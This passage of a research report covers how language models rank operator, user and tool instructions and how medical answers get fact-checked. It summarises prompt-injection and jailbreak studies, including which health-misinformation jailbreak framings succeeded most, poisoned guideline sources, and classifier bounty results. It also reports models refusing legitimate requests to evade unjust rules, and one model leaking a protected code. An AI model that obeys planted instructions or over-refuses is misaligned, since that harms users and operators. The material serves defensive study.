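Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But they placed the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked position, so the ranking alone does not explain why the model resisted them. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack. That would also explain why it more often refused harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks.

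### The ranking in the Model Spec

The 2024 ranking put the operator at the top, but OpenAI later placed its own rules above the operator. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes an earlier revision of the Model Spec that ranked platform rules first, then operators, then users. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five levels of authority in the document: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root covers OpenAI's hard rules, and guideline covers its most easily overridden defaults.

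The October 2026 revision kept this structure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Such context could help a model interpret a vague instruction, but an attacker may have influenced some of it.

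According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised policy and that it was exploring new training methods. The tests below therefore can't show how well the revised policy works.

### Training on conflicts that a program can grade

The most detailed public account of OpenAI's later training is by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. In this report's terms, their ranking is

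$$\text{OpenAI} \succ \text{operator} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}.$$

They define the correct behaviour by elimination. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th source would accept, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

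Suppose an operator requires answers in English and a user asks for a French answer of under 50 words. The two language instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the user's request for French. Read literally, the formula would discard the word limit too, because it treats all of the user's instructions as one set. The researchers' explanation in words is more sensible, since it discards only the conflicting instruction, and the model should answer in English in under 50 words.

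Training a model to rank instructions by their source is harder than defining the ranking. A model can break a rule because the task was too difficult rather than because it ranked the sources wrongly. A language model that grades the answers can be fooled. The model being trained can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple enough for a short Python program to grade. A higher-ranked message might require valid JSON or forbid the model from revealing a PIN. Some tasks combine up to six such rules. Others include harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions say is not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

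During training, a second model without safeguards wrote the lower-ranked messages. It tested whether each message made the current version of the model in training break the rule, and used the result to revise the message within a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore became harder as the model in training improved. That model then answered each finished message several times, the Python program scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely.

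The table shows results for GPT-5 mini. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's message against the user's | 84% | 95% |
| Operator's message against the user's | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's message against the operator's | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
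| Wins against the older model o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains held up fairly well against human attackers. The researchers paid 127 testers to attack the models and refine their attempts, with a bounty for success. The testers broke GPT-5 mini's rules in 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the model also checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1%.

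The prompt injection test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the model's 100% score doesn't mean it is immune. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model on the IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

The training left scores in mathematics and science about the same. The researchers call the losses in chat quality slight, though they could matter to a company that competes on chat quality. When the researchers repeated the training without the harmless requests that look forbidden, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but helpfulness on a separate safety test was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. A model can evidently gain robustness by refusing more, so a robustness score means little without a score for harmless requests.

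### Where models still follow the wrong source

The broadest comparison of models is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from HiddenLayer, the security company that publicised imitation policy files. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions from different sources. In some, the user challenged the operator's rule. In the rest, text from a tool, such as an email or a product description, contained instructions to change how the model handled the user's task. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked source ranged from 32.9% for Qwen3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4.

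The averages in the table cover all 32 configurations.

| What the higher source required | Operator over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| Permitted targets for a tool | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Keeping information confidential | 82.0% | 80.3% |
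| Permitted tool actions | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Completing the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Models resisted planted instructions to take conspicuous actions more often than planted instructions to mislead. They refused to close unrelated support tickets in 94.0% of trials, but when a tool's text told them to misreport its contents, they resisted in only 45.4%. A security test that checks only for unauthorised actions would miss cases where the model gives the user a false account of a document.

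Models didn't always follow simple absolute rules either. When an operator banned all tool calls, they obeyed only 53.2% of the time, although they obeyed a ban on one specific tool 89.5% of the time.

The averages don't show how much the leading models had improved. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool text, while Qwen3 235B resisted 5.4% of them. Grok 4.20 followed the operator over the user 92.7% of the time but the user over tool text only 61.2% of the time, so a model can do well on the first kind of conflict without doing well on the second.

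Refusals could in principle have inflated these scores. The researchers checked 10,000 cases in which the model resisted instructions in tool text, and in about 96% of them it had also fully or substantially completed the user's task.

Stricter wording helped on average. Adding a system prompt instruction to ignore attempts to override a rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked the model to break the rule. Detailed warnings about tool text raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied by model. Compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

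Stating the ranking had barely helped the airline agents, but those agents ran on different models and faced different attacks. Users in the benchmark mostly asked for something the rule plainly forbade, while the most effective airline customers made false claims.

### More levels and longer conversations

An agent may receive instructions from more than four kinds of source. In a group chat, an administrator may outrank a moderator, who outranks an ordinary member, though all three are "users". Zhang and colleagues therefore attached a priority number to each instruction and gave models 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. None of the conflicts was presented as an attack. In a typical coding task, one instruction specifies indents of two spaces, another specifies four, and the model should follow the one with the higher priority.

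Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% of tasks correct, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4%. The researchers contrast this with the more than 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, since one missed instruction fails the whole task. The tasks outside coding have an average of 12.8 instructions in force. A model that got each of them right 93% of the time, independently, would pass only

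$$0.93^{12.8} \approx 0.40.$$

Scoring is only part of the explanation. When the researchers added levels and conflicts but kept the number of instructions the model had to satisfy the same, accuracy still fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions. Changing the priority numbers without changing their order also reversed GPT-5.4's result on 16.4% of coding tasks, though some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

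GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose with more reasoning, from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the highest setting. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no published training method had gone beyond three or four levels of instruction priority. The paper proposes a method for five.

A model can fail to follow even a two-level ranking when a long conversation separates the instructions. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) inserted harmless exchanges between an operator's rule and a conflicting request from the user. They read the models' written reasoning to find the first step that went wrong. A model can overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly and still break the rule in its answer.

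Models generally failed more often when the instructions were farther apart, but different models failed at different steps. Qwen3.6 35B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together and overlooked the operator's rule when they were far apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety rules, it had usually reasoned correctly first. In one conversation, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions in another form at the user's request and included the code.

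In a simple test, the operator allowed only English and the user asked for French. Gemma 4 31B obeyed the operator in 61.7% of trials after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When asked only whether the user's message conflicted with a higher instruction, the model was almost always right, so it could recognize the conflict but often didn't act on it.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability as a defence. In one version, the model checks the input for conflicts while it starts answering, and restarts with a warning if it finds one. In the other, it reviews and repairs its finished draft. Reviewing the draft reduced violations of ordinary rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but increased the typical response time by 48%, compared with 17% for checking the input.

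Neither check solved the problem. When attacks adapted to GPT-5.3's replies, the better check reduced the number that succeeded by 45%. The check on the input had detected a conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model again failed after recognising the conflict. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the review often approved refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect.

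### Factual claims and dishonest operators

A model can't use the ranking to determine whether a user's factual claim is true. If an airline's operator rule allows refunds only for customers with insurance, and a customer falsely claims to have it, a model that believes the claim will find no conflict with the rule. It can grant the refund and still follow the ranking perfectly. The conflict would be obvious only if the customer demanded a refund regardless of insurance.

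The ranking does help with claims about who is speaking. A user's message remains a user's message even if it contains a fake operator announcement, and the training by Guo and colleagues improved resistance to such impersonation. Some models, however, give more weight to a claimed job title than to the actual source. In tests by Zeng, Lee and colleagues (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 14.2% of trials. When both instructions came from the user, and one cited someone senior such as a CEO and the other someone junior, it followed the senior person in 42.5%.

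Zeng and colleagues enforce the ranking without further training. Their method finds the parts of the model where the lower-ranked instruction influences the first word of the answer more than the higher-ranked one does. There, it scales up the stored numbers that represent the higher-ranked instruction and scales down those for the lower-ranked one. This raised obedience to the system prompt from below 18% to as much as 92%. The method enforces whichever order it is given, and the researchers also used it to make models favour the junior person over the senior one.

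*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to rank instructions by source gives more influence to anything with a privileged label, so a wrong label becomes a security problem. Even when the labels are correct, better training on the ranking also makes the model more likely to follow a dishonest operator's order to answer falsely, unless the developer's own limits rank above that order.

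This makes the unchanged row in OpenAI's results important. The training made GPT-5 mini much better at following the operator's instructions over the user's, but no better at following OpenAI's over the operator's. That row comes from a single internal test, based on conversations in which people attacked earlier OpenAI models, and 86% is a decent score. It still suggests that developers need separate training and reporting for conflicts between their own instructions and the operator's.

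### Models that won't help users break unjust rules

Deference is also harmful when the rule is bad. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule changed retroactively. They had a language model write 1,290 requests, covering 19 kinds of authority from governments to landlords. Some were controls in which the rule was fair. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. A filter kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the problem.

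Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. They distinguished these requests from the controls to some extent, helping with 24.6% of them and only 4.2% of the controls. Dangerous information explains at most some of the refusals, since the models still refused 59.6% of the time when helping required none.

In 57.5% of responses about bad rules, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve to be obeyed, but it often refused to help anyway. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive but did not necessarily have better judgement.

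The 75.4% includes answers that offered sympathy or an alternative but no way around the rule. A model that told a tenant how to file a discrimination complaint would count as refusing, though this may be better advice than how to deceive the landlord. The judge, another language model, classified about 70% of the refusals as citing some harm separate from breaking the rule. If that were right, refusals without such a reason would make up only about 23% of all responses. Pattison and colleagues think the 70% is too high, and human reviewers also found that the judge identified such harms too readily.

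Training on the instruction hierarchy probably didn't cause the refusals. The researchers used no system prompt, so no operator's instruction outranked the user's, and they attribute the refusals to safety training. An operator's rule might make models even more deferential, but testing that would require repeating the requests with the landlord's or employer's instructions in the system prompt.

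Models also had only the user's word that a rule was unjust. The study can ignore this because its cases were designed so that the user's claim is true, but a deployed model can't. If it helped everyone who called a rule unfair, the customer who wanted a forbidden refund could get it by calling the refund policy unfair.

### Fixed rules against judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's constitution leaves most decisions to judgement. Askell and colleagues make it the final authority, so all of Anthropic's other guidance for Claude should agree with it, but they admit that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's policy began with more explicit rules and a formal ranking. Its 2026 revision keeps firm safety boundaries, but says models should understand people's intentions instead of carrying out instructions literally.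 凤凰网 likens this to Anthropic's approach.

Fixed rules are predictable and harder to argue with. If an agent may issue a refund only when the database shows insurance, the customer's story is irrelevant. Developers can also test such rules easily. Guo and colleagues could train with reliable automatic grading because their rules were simple, and they left out tasks such as jailbreaks, where a program can't determine what counts as a violation. But a model may still break an absolute rule, as the 53.2% compliance with a complete ban on tools shows.

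Judgement is better suited to cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, or where the rule itself is the problem. The tenant who faces illegal discrimination needs a model that can tell a bad rule from a good one. But attackers can exploit the same flexibility. A customer can argue that the company never meant its refund policy to apply to someone in their position, and a model that tries to follow the company's intention has to consider the argument.

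Judgement is also harder to teach. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because the considerations in them all favour the same answer, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example would be one where two of the values conflict, such as respect for the operator's instructions and honesty towards the user. *Blind Refusal* suggests that teaching a model to notice such considerations isn't enough, since the models often discussed them and then refused anyway.

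The choice between a fixed rule and the model's judgement can reasonably depend on whether anyone can check the deciding fact and how much harm a mistake would do. A fixed rule with a database check makes sense for airline refunds, because the airline can look up a ticket's insurance and a mistaken refund costs it money. Judgement is reasonable when a user wants help evading a dress code they call absurd, since nobody can verify that claim but helping does little damage even if the user has exaggerated. The difficult requests combine an uncheckable story with a serious risk, such as when a user claims that an illegitimate government is blocking access to a dangerous drug. In these cases a fixed prohibition will sometimes fail an honest person, while a model using judgement has to rely on evidence that a liar could supply just as easily.

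## Checking claims and answers in medicine and other sensitive fields

An operator can check claims and answers against outside evidence that a liar usually can't change, such as an airline's bookings or the leaflet that comes with a drug. This can catch falsehoods even when the model has accepted the user's framing. The table lists four kinds of check in the order they happen.

| Check | Framing it catches | Framing it misses |
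|---|---|---|
| User's claims against records | False claims about a ticket, an approval or a diagnosis | Claims about matters that no record covers |
| Genuine sources for the model | Invented facts, worlds and references | Forgeries that have entered the source collection |
| Screening of the answer | Harmful or false answers, whoever asked for them | Disguised answers, and accurate answers based on a user's lie |
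| Human review | Cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules | Lies that the reviewer can't check either |

The operator runs most of these checks, so they give little protection when the operator wants the model to give false answers. In that case, only screening by the model's developer is likely to help.

### Checking a user's claims against records

A record check is most reliable when an ordinary program does it, as Tool-Guard did for the shop agent. But such a program can miss violations that depend on what the customer said.

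Medical records are harder to check because much of their content is free text. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits a text about a patient into statements and finds the relevant entries in the patient's notes. A language model then decides whether the notes support each statement, contradict it or don't address it. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The system rejected that statement because the notes gave a procedure as the reason.

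To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. The system agreed with their combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because a combined verdict contains fewer errors than one person's, so they don't support Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician. Two clinicians who were each right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would agree only about $0.94^2 \approx 88\%$ of the time.

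The clinicians also disagreed most about the statements that at least one of them marked as unsupported, which matter most here. Agreement on these was only 31% to 34%, about what results when two people agree and the third dissents.

A record check can't settle a claim that the records don't cover, such as a patient's account of what they took this morning. If someone has altered the record, a claim that matches the altered version will pass the check even if it is false.

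### Cautionary instructions

An easier option is to tell the model to be careful about details that may be false. Unlike the checks in the table, this still depends on the model. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted fabricated details in clinical prompts and counted how often models repeated or elaborated on them. In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) did the same with GPT-5, planting one fabricated detail in each case.

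| Model | No instruction | Cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models in the first study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 accepted more fabrications than GPT-4o without the instruction but far fewer with it. It could evidently recognise most of them but didn't object unless prompted to. Adding one sentence to the system prompt is well worth it for an operator, though a failure rate of 7.67% is still about one case in thirteen.

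The instruction probably works best on things that don't exist, such as an invented disease. It helps less with plausible false statements, such as a patient's false claim to have no allergies, because nothing in the wording looks suspicious. It might also make a model doubt a real but rare diagnosis.

### Giving the model genuine sources

Models can make far fewer errors with retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions for problems. Without retrieval, it invented something in 19.7% of them, such as a drug interaction or a wrong dose. When retrieval supplied the drugs' package inserts, the rate fell to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two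 drugs, where the model had to combine information from several inserts.

Asking the model for references is a poor substitute for checking its claims. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 outscored senior trainees in a surgical examination, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) calls for an exact quotation from the source as well as a reference. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a language model only has to judge whether it supports the claim. A quotation from an invented guideline fails the program's check unless someone has added that guideline to the collection of sources.

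The collection therefore has to be trustworthy. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell genuine guidelines from altered ones. For each of 500 cases, 21 models chose between a genuine excerpt and a copy with one harmful change, such as a missing drug warning. They chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Reasoning models chose correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the others.

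Accuracy depended more on the order of the two excerpts than on the model. The models were right 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first and 36.7% when it came second. In two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the excerpts as equivalent, so it had apparently missed the change. The researchers report that models did worst on changes that affect patient safety, but their counts for the types of change add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the study made, which makes this breakdown less reliable.

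An operator could have the model make each choice twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and send any inconsistent result to a person. A safer approach would be to take the choice away from the model and load guidelines only from the organisations that publish them.

### A fact-checking pipeline, step by step

The same sources can serve to check an answer after the model has written it. Suppose that a user takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and proposes a game in which painkillers never interact with other drugs. The user then asks about ibuprofen for a sore back. The model, following the game, answers that ibuprofen relieves back pain, that it doesn't raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and that the user has no history of bleeding problems. A fact-checking pipeline would handle this answer in four steps:

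1. It splits the answer into three claims, about pain relief, the interaction and the user's history.
2. It retrieves the passages on pain relief and interactions from the package insert. The insert has nothing on this user's history.
3. A checking model compares each claim with the evidence. The first is supported and the second is refuted. The third has no evidence either way.
4. The pipeline rewrites the second claim to warn that the combination can cause bleeding, and checks it again. If the rewritten claim also fails, the pipeline withholds the answer.

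The checking model receives the claims and the insert but not the game, so the game's rule can't influence it. Without that context, it might also wrongly "correct" clearly labelled fiction. The third claim remains unresolved unless the pipeline can also search the user's medical record, and a user who lied about their history could still get unsafe advice.

Splitting an answer into small claims can also remove context. For example, "The dose is safe" may be true only under a condition stated in the previous sentence. *MedSNIP* (2026) therefore groups related clauses and checks them together. *MedFact* (2025) allows five verdicts: supported, partially supported, refuted, uncertain and not applicable. This suits health misinformation, which is often partly true, according to *Generative AI and health misinformation*.

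### How often the checking model is wrong

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of such a pipeline. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim in the answers against the five most relevant passages from four European guidelines, and the pipeline rewrote the claims that the checking model refuted. The researchers ran the whole test three times with each of four search methods, then reviewed all 606 claims that the checking model had refuted on its first pass.

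| What the audit found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| A genuine error | 284 (47%) |
| A mistake by the checking model | 235 (39%) |
| A difference between the guideline and another source | 50 (8%) |
| A difference between versions of a guideline | 37 (6%) |

Fewer than half of the alarms were right. This can happen even with a fairly accurate checking model if most claims are true to begin with. Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and a checking model that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

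$$\frac{0.90 \times 50}{0.90 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 950} = \frac{45}{92.5} \approx 49\%.$$

The last two rows of the table show that sources can disagree without anyone being wrong. About one alarm in seven came from such a disagreement. A pipeline needs a policy for these cases, such as using the newest guideline or telling the user that experts differ. Counting the sources on each side doesn't settle the disagreement, because several papers may report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that checking models give such repeated evidence too much weight.

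Correcting an answer can introduce new errors. After the final corrections, the checking model still refuted 76 claims, but 27 of them were correct. The correction step had introduced about a third of the other 49, which were wrong.

Even so, the pipeline cut genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, about a tenth of the original level, and the project cost $51.82. The 1.7% appears to cover only errors that the checking model still flagged at the end. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the pipeline's verdicts and found errors that suggest a further 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

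Repeating the check helps. One run caught 36% to 41% of the known genuine errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. If each run independently catches 40%, three should catch

$$1-(1-0.4)^3 \approx 78\%,$$

so the misses look more like chance than like errors the pipeline could never detect. When Masimov and colleagues gave 906 of the decisions to a second checking model, it agreed with the first 74.2% of the time. The two would have agreed on nearly half by chance, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers conclude that the checking model, more than the model that writes the answers, limits how reliable the system can be.

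Panels of models may be more reliable. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, adding more checking models reduced the number of false claims accepted. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the majority vote of several models agreed with a panel of seven doctors better than one expert did (0.81 versus 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But that test only checked whether a summary contained the key facts that doctors had chosen, so a summary with all of those facts and an invented one would have passed.

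Catching most errors may not be enough if an answer contains several. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an agent that diagnosed simulated patients and often invented a patient's statements or test results. A second model blocked 532 of its 728 inventions, or 73%. The rest still affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. With an average of 3.4 inventions per case, this is about what one would expect, since the chance that at least one gets through is

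$$1-0.73^{3.4} \approx 66\%.$$

An improved version of the agent invented less, and the share of affected cases fell to 43.5%. The second model blocked 78% of the inventions, only a slightly higher share than before.

### Detecting misinformation that jailbreaks produce

In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) examined whether software can detect false health claims that someone has deliberately extracted from a model. They had GPT-3.5 write jailbreaks on three topics: colloidal silver, a supposed link between COVID-19 vaccines and mpox, and the claim that the pandemic was a hoax. They kept 109 that worked and ran each three times on three models.

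The success rate was 89% for Llama 3.1 8B, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 81% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Since the researchers kept only jailbreaks that worked on GPT-3.5, the figures for the other two models measure how well a successful jailbreak transfers, not how often a new one would work. Jailbreaks that cited leaked documents or secret proof succeeded most often (94%), followed by those set in an alternate reality (91%). Those built around an invented crisis succeeded least often (59%).

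Gemini matched a human's judgement of whether an answer contained misinformation in all 20 sampled answers, GPT-3.5 in 95% and Llama in 50%. Across all 981 answers, Gemini wrongly flagged 18, all of which repeated the false claim before rejecting it. A filter like this would block some of the answers that users most need, because a good correction usually has to mention the false claim.

Hussain and colleagues also trained simple classifiers based on word frequencies. These distinguished the jailbroken answers from accurate Reddit posts 99.3% of the time and from false Reddit posts 99.0% of the time. Because both the answers and the posts in the second comparison were false, the classifiers must have relied on something other than falsehood, most likely the difference in style between a chatbot and a Reddit user. When they had to separate accurate Reddit posts from false ones, accuracy fell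 to 86.5%. The audit didn't test whether they could separate a chatbot's false answers from its accurate ones, which is what an operator would need.

Gemini flagged 160 of the 2,476 Reddit posts as misinformation, but a manual check found that 20 of the flagged posts, or one in eight, weren't. Some were jokes or people's accounts of their own side effects. The researchers report a false positive rate of 0.8%, which is correct as a share of all posts but gives little idea of how often a flag is wrong.

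Another screening method compares answers with a network of established medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of harmful answers this way, and that 81.3% of the answers they flagged were harmful. This method can check a claim's content instead of its style, but only if the network covers the subject.

### Output classifiers trained from written rules

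For dangerous content, a developer can train a classifier that recognises forbidden categories instead of one that checks facts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) begins with written rules that define harmful and permitted content. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial training examples, varies those examples, and adds many harmless texts so that the classifiers don't block too much. One classifier reads the user's prompt and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

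Separating prompt and answer left a gap, because an answer in disguised language could look harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of it with a classifier that reads the two together. This made the system more expensive, so they added a cheap first stage. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway, scores every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

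$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the result is too high, the system blocks the answer. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Paid testers tried to find a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts the methods that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first row is for a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

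| System | Successful methods | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the lowest rate of successful methods per attempt, about a quarter of the first system's, and none of the methods answered all eight questions. The numbers are small, however. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 methods in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, since

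$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. Experts outside the bounty programme also found ways to defeat the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The reductions in refusals and computation are clearer. The original system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. Over a month of real traffic, the new one flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests per million instead of 3,800. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the share wrongly refused is probably lower. If the first row's system also increased computation by about 23%, the new one increases it by less than 1%.

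These classifiers can stop an answer about weapons whether a game, a forged policy or a required format produced it. They don't cover unauthorised refunds or false claims about vaccines. Extending them to misinformation would be difficult, because it is much easier to write a rule that names a forbidden subject than one that lists every false statement about a permitted subject.

Classifiers for a company's own rules have been much less accurate. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract rules from the design documents of two applications, one for personnel questions and one for a security team, and then used the rules to screen inputs and outputs. With GPT-4o, the screening was right 68% to 73% of the time. Extraction was worse, with the best model finding 53% of the rules that engineers had identified in the personnel documents and 19% in the security documents.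 Kholkar and Ahuja had engineers review the extracted rules before use, which is essential when so many are missed, because the classifier can enforce only the rules it is given.

### Human review and Utah's prescribing pilot

Checking everything by hand takes too long. The clinicians who tested VeriFact spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 judgements, about two and a half minutes each. At that pace, a clinician would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 claims. Reviewers can work faster by rating a text as a whole. In a study that *Artificial Authority* describes, doctors needed about 10 minutes to rate a summary and a model needed 22 seconds.

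Tired reviewers may also miss errors, and frequent false alarms could make this worse. A doctor who finds that half of a pipeline's warnings are wrong, as in the cardiology test, may stop reading them carefully. Operators therefore have good reason to limit what the model can do, so that reviewers have fewer serious errors to catch.

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah also added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests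 AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The short list of permitted drugs protects patients even if someone completely deceives the model. A forged guideline could persuade the model that thalidomide cures acne, but the model still couldn't prescribe it. The list doesn't stop a patient from lying about an allergy, and a doctor relying only on the patient's answers may not notice the lie either.

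The staged review is good at finding common errors but not rare ones. The table gives the chance that doctors find at least one serious error, assuming they recognise every error they review.

| Error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

An error that affects one patient in a thousand would therefore probably go unnoticed until the third stage, when doctors check only a sample. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but 500 reviewed cases would be far too few to justify the same reduction in oversight for drugs that can kill. The first 500 cases are also weaker evidence about the system if the company later changes the model, so a major update would be a good reason to return to the first stage.
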